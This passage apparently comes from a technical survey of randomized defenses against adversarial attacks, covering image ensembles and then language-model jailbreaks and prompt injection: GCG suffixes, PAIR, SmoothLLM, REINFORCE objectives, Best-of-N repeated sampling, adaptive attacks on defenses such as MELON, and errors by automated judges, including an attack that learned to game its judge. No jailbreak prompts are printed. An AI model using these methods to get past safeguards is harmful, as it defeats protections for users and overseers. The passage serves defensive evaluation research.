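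These mixtures did about as well as deterministic ensembles, as the threshold theorem would suggest, although that theorem covers only two classes. A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks scored 52.15%, almost the same as the BARRE mixture, but it had to run all four networks on every image. The defender could also adversarially train one larger network, which, according to the same paper, can match a deterministic ensemble in both robustness and computation.

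Meunier and colleagues had earlier trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They improved on adversarial training by just over one point, and training the largest mixture took about twelve times as long. They reported the better of two runs and used an attack that predates ARC, so this is weak evidence of a real improvement.

### Mixing existing defenses

Rathbun and colleagues applied the game to existing defenses, including BaRT, adversarial training and Trash is Treasure, in a framework they call Game theoretic Mixed Experts. The defender chooses from a finite list of defenses, some of which combine several models by voting, and the attacker chooses from a finite list of attacks. Once an evaluator has measured every defense against every attack, linear programming finds the best probabilities for both players.

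Rathbun and colleagues mixed defenses because attacks on one rarely worked on another. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images transferred between defenses only 21.62% of the time on average. Only 0.8% of the images computed against BaRT with one transformation fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer. The best single defense had a robust accuracy of 52.00%. They report that mixing increased robustness over any individual defense by 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet.

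This solution is optimal only against the attacks on the list. Suppose defense A keeps 10% accuracy under an attack aimed at it and 80% under an attack aimed at B, and the reverse is true for B. An even mixture then keeps 45% under either attack. If someone finds a joint attack that leaves both defenses at 30%, the mixture's robust accuracy falls to 30%.

Rathbun and colleagues did include joint attacks. Their Multi-Agent Gradient Expectation attack adds up weighted gradients from several defenses, averaging over random draws where a defense needs it. But summing gradients can produce a perturbation that fools none of the defenses, as PGD on the average loss did with the two linear classifiers. An attack like ARC, which handles the defenses one at a time, would be a useful further test.

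A single perturbation can also fool several defenses even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a mixture of three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives networks different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on images computed against the others. PGD on the average loss reduced the mixture's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. Since the defense picked each network a third of the time, ARC must have found perturbations that fooled at least two of the three on most images.

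## Randomized defenses of language models

Attackers of language models look for text that makes the model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give (a jailbreak) or follow instructions hidden in a document or web page (a prompt injection). Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack works. Unlike robust accuracy, this rate is higher when the defense is worse.

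The outcome can be random for two reasons. A defense may randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it, much as random resizing alters an image. The model also usually samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, though small rounding differences can still change the answer.

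### Why an attacker can't simply average gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. PGD can't move a token by a small amount, because the model accepts nothing in between two tokens. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses gradients only as a guide. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and tries to make the answer begin with a fixed phrase of agreement. At each step, it uses the gradient to pick candidate token replacements, tries several hundred of them, and keeps the best.

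A defense that changes characters at random creates another obstacle, because one altered letter can split a token into several. Two perturbed copies of a prompt may then contain different numbers of tokens, so their gradients have different dimensions and the attacker can't average them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, met this problem within several steps when they tried to attack their own defense. They conclude that GCG can't adapt to the defense because the defense has no derivative. Athalye and colleagues' term for this is a shattered gradient. A shattered gradient stops one kind of attack but doesn't show that successful prompts are rare.

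### SmoothLLM's vote over perturbed prompts

SmoothLLM makes n copies of a prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The defense then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict. Robey and colleagues designed it after finding that GCG's suffixes often stop working when a few characters change.

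They compared it with a perplexity filter, which has no randomness and rejects text that a language model finds very improbable. They also tested PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary language. These are the attack success rates with ten copies and 5% of characters changed:

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
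| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM and the filter both stop nearly all GCG attacks, so blocking GCG's gibberish suffixes doesn't require randomness. SmoothLLM does better than the filter against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeds on nearly half the requests to Vicuna.

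Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee. They assume that a suffix works if fewer than c of its characters change and fails otherwise. If α is the chance that one perturbed copy gets a harmless answer, the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{n-t}.$$

The result depends heavily on c, the number of character changes needed to make the suffix fail. The average prompt in the Llama 2 tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With ten copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the formula gives a 99% chance of stopping a suffix that fails after 8 changes, but only about a 0.1% chance if the suffix fails after 12. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for a suffix that still works after more changes, just as an attacker uses EOT to find an image that still works after many rotations. Randomized smoothing's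 guarantee for images is stronger because it covers every perturbation below a certain size, including ones designed to defeat it.

To test an adaptive attack, Robey and colleagues replaced random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters in the prompt. All copies then had the same number of tokens, so the attack could average their gradients. The resulting suffixes were no more effective against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the token-replacing version may approximate SmoothLLM poorly, as the BPDA networks did BaRT.

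Changing characters also makes the model less useful. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defense replaced one block of characters in each of 20 copies, and to 64.3% when it replaced scattered characters. In both cases it changed 5% of the text.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant meant to avoid this loss. It returns the model's answer to the original prompt unless every copy gets a harmful answer. Taken literally, this rule would let an attack through whenever even one copy got a safe answer, which is hard to reconcile with the reported GCG success rates of 0% to 2%.

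*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. That should help with ordinary questions, but it may also preserve attacks that rely on meaning, such as PAIR's. Gao and colleagues' argument about invariance also applies, because a model that responds the same way to every rewording gets no protection from random rewording.

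### Averaging scores instead of gradients

An attacker can still optimize an expectation by averaging scores. For each candidate prompt, the attacker runs the defended model m times, scores the answers for harmfulness and keeps the candidates with the best averages. This requires only the model's outputs. Some candidates will score well by luck, so the attacker should score the top candidates again on new runs.

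Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to the model's sampled answers. GCG makes one fixed opening phrase more likely, but a model can begin with that phrase and still give a harmless answer. Their attack instead looks for the prompt x that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)],$$

where y is a sampled answer and R(y) is a judge model's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. If those estimates are accurate, the objective equals the chance of a harmful answer on a single try. Its gradient is

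$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)\right].$$

This is the score-function term that ordinary EOT omits. Here it is the whole gradient, because the prompt affects the score only by changing which answers are likely. To reduce the variance, the attack subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other answers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R(y_i)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)\right)\nabla_x\log P(y_i\mid x).$$

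If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the attack makes the harmful answer more likely and the other three less likely. If the answers are independent samples from the model, the subtraction adds no bias.

In practice, Geisler and colleagues use at most four answers per step, and only one is a random sample. The others are the fixed phrase of agreement, the model's most likely answer and a harmful answer, once the attack has found one. Including these chosen answers biases the estimate, but early in the attack a few random samples would probably all be refusals and give the attack little direction.

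On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Adding a random answer to the fixed phrase gave no improvement on Llama 3. Adding a known harmful answer raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely answer as well raised it to 73%. Choosing replacement tokens at random and using the new objective only to pick the best candidate also beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so much of the gain seems to come from better scoring of candidates rather than better gradients.

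### Small chances and many tries

The attacker can also submit the same prompt repeatedly, as in the worst-of-n score for images. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 63%. But some requests are harder than others, so the average chance per try isn't enough to predict the success rate after many tries.

If the chance that a try succeeds varies smoothly across requests, the share of requests with no success can fall as a power law in the number of tries. After r tries, the requests with no success are mostly those with a chance below about 1/r. If the share of requests with a chance below u is proportional to $u^a$ for small u, the share with no success is proportional to $r^{-a}$. With a = 1/2, making ten times as many tries cuts that share to about a third. For any single request, the chance of no success still falls exponentially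 with the number of tries.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chances with a Beta distribution, which has this shape near zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the measured curves don't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve becomes exponential after very many tries, which the paper finds could result from using a limited set of requests. A finite set has a hardest request, and if that request has a chance p of succeeding on each try, the remaining failures disappear exponentially once r is well above 1/p.

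### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested an attack that relies on repetition alone. The attack makes small random changes to a request, submits each version once and stops when an answer is harmful. It uses neither gradients nor information from earlier failures. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, it succeeded on 41% with up to 100 tries, while a single try with the unchanged request worked 0.6% of the time.

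The attack and SmoothLLM both use random character changes, but for opposite purposes. The changes break an optimized suffix, but they can also turn the refusal of a plain request into a harmful answer. A service that perturbed each prompt once and returned the answer might therefore help an attacker who keeps trying. SmoothLLM's vote reduces this risk as long as most perturbed copies get a refusal.

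Most of the successes depended partly on luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful text prompts at temperature 1, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. But the attack still worked when they removed the model's randomness by setting the temperature to 0, because the random changes to the request gave the attacker new chances. Success rates on text fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points. This supports the earlier objection to Lucas and colleagues' comparison, that an attacker facing a deterministic model can change the input between tries.

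Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = C\,r^{-b}$$

to results from 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 points, though the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable. A curve can therefore be useful for forecasting over one order of magnitude even if it isn't exactly the right law.

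Evaluators can use stored results to calculate the success rate for fewer tries than they ran. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a formula for this, equivalent to one minus Wang and colleagues' estimate for images. The paper warns that the result describes a real attacker only if the stored tries are genuinely different. If neither the prompt nor the system varies, a hundred stored answers count as one try.

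### Forecasting rare answers

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from the chance $p_i$ that prompt i produces a given harmful behavior. If users send n different prompts once each, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

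The most dangerous prompts contribute much of this risk, but a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's chance $p_i$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p_i)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare large values, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

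They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most cases they measured the probability of a specific harmful text instead of sampling full answers. Predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

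These forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model's answers.

### Dividing effort between better prompts and more answers

Attackers with limited computing power can improve a prompt or draw more answers to the one they have. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared these options on 100 HarmBench requests and four fairly small open models. One GCG step cost 92 times as much computation as sampling an additional answer, yet the standard attack generates only one answer, at the end. These are GCG's success rates with one answer and with 50:

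| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B with additional safety training | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |

Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to break off harmful answers. If every request to Gemma had a 25% chance of success per answer, almost all would succeed within 50 answers. Only 73% did, so the chance of success must vary widely between requests.

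Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request and less safe with 50. Beyer and colleagues present this as a change in the ranking, but with only 100 requests, gaps of 7 and 8 points could be due to chance. The increases in success rate from one answer to 50 are better established. Even without an attack, the success rate on Llama 3.1 at temperature 0.7 rose from 12% with one answer to 61% with 1,000.

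They also found that many attacks barely improve their starting prompts. Of the five they tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better ones. GCG's gains came mainly from reducing refusals, while the answers that weren't refusals became no more harmful.

The best objective can also depend on how many answers the attacker draws. Beyer and colleagues tried an objective that makes the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1, it did worse than GCG's usual objective with one answer (29% compared with 37%) but slightly better with 50 (84% compared with 79%). More variety makes a typical answer less useful to the attacker, but it also makes an attacker who draws many answers more likely to find a harmful one.

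### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. They report success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend the other three.

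None of the 12 defenses, as the paper describes them, randomly perturbs the prompt, so the study does not directly test defenses like SmoothLLM. Two of them depend on information hidden from the attacker, much as a randomized defense depends on a random draw the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded against MELON on 76% of tests with Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker did not know about the defense, and on 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

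Circuit breakers show how much the result depends on the attack. All of these figures are for HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with a fixed phrase | 2% | Geisler and colleagues |
| GCG with the expected harmfulness score | 23% | Geisler and colleagues |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 tries | 52% | Hughes and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning adapted to the defense | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |

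The studies used different judges and numbers of requests, so the gaps are approximate. Still, a defender who tested only the first attack would have badly overestimated the defense.

The successful searches didn't need many queries. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 per test, and the median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios that both it and human attackers tried, while at least one person succeeded in each. These figures count the first success, so they measure the risk from a persistent attacker rather than how reliably one prompt works. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

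### Judge errors grow with the number of tries

Sampling thousands of answers usually requires an automated judge, whose errors also accumulate. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a request that never produces a harmful answer will appear to have a 1% chance of producing one on each try.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the scoring method. When unchanged requests were submitted repeatedly, a check for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a language model acting as judge gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%. SmoothLLM's evaluation had a similar problem. When the defense changed too many characters, the model often replied that the prompt made no sense. The check counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

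Beyer and colleagues asked two people to review 400 answers that their judge had marked as harmful. The judge was right on 59% of the answers from ordinary single-answer attacks, and on 54% of the answers from repeated sampling where it had marked only one answer as harmful. Correcting for these errors lowered their estimate of GCG's success rate on Gemma from 25% to 20% with one answer, and from 73% to 70% with 50 answers.

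Both corrections look too small. Multiplying 25% by 59% gives 15%, and the published 20% would require a judge that is right about 80% of the time. The correction for 50 answers estimates the chance that at least one marked answer is harmful. If the judge is right 54% of the time and its errors are independent, five marked answers include a harmful one 98% of the time. But answers to the same request are often similar, so a judge that is wrong about one may be wrong about all of them, and the chance could then be as low as 54%.

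Judge errors can also make an attack look weaker. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once the judge marked an answer as harmful, then reviewed these answers by hand. If they disagreed with the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though more tries might have succeeded. They say this is why some of their success curves level off.

An attack that optimizes the judge's score is a harder problem because it can search for the judge's mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attack learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which gave them no information about the defense, so they checked all their reported successes by hand. The judge's answers can also be random, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* notes that sampling the judge repeatedly can have effects similar to sampling the model.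 An evaluator can limit these errors by keeping the judge's verdict on each answer constant, reporting results for several numbers of tries, and reviewing a random sample of the marked answers by hand at each number.
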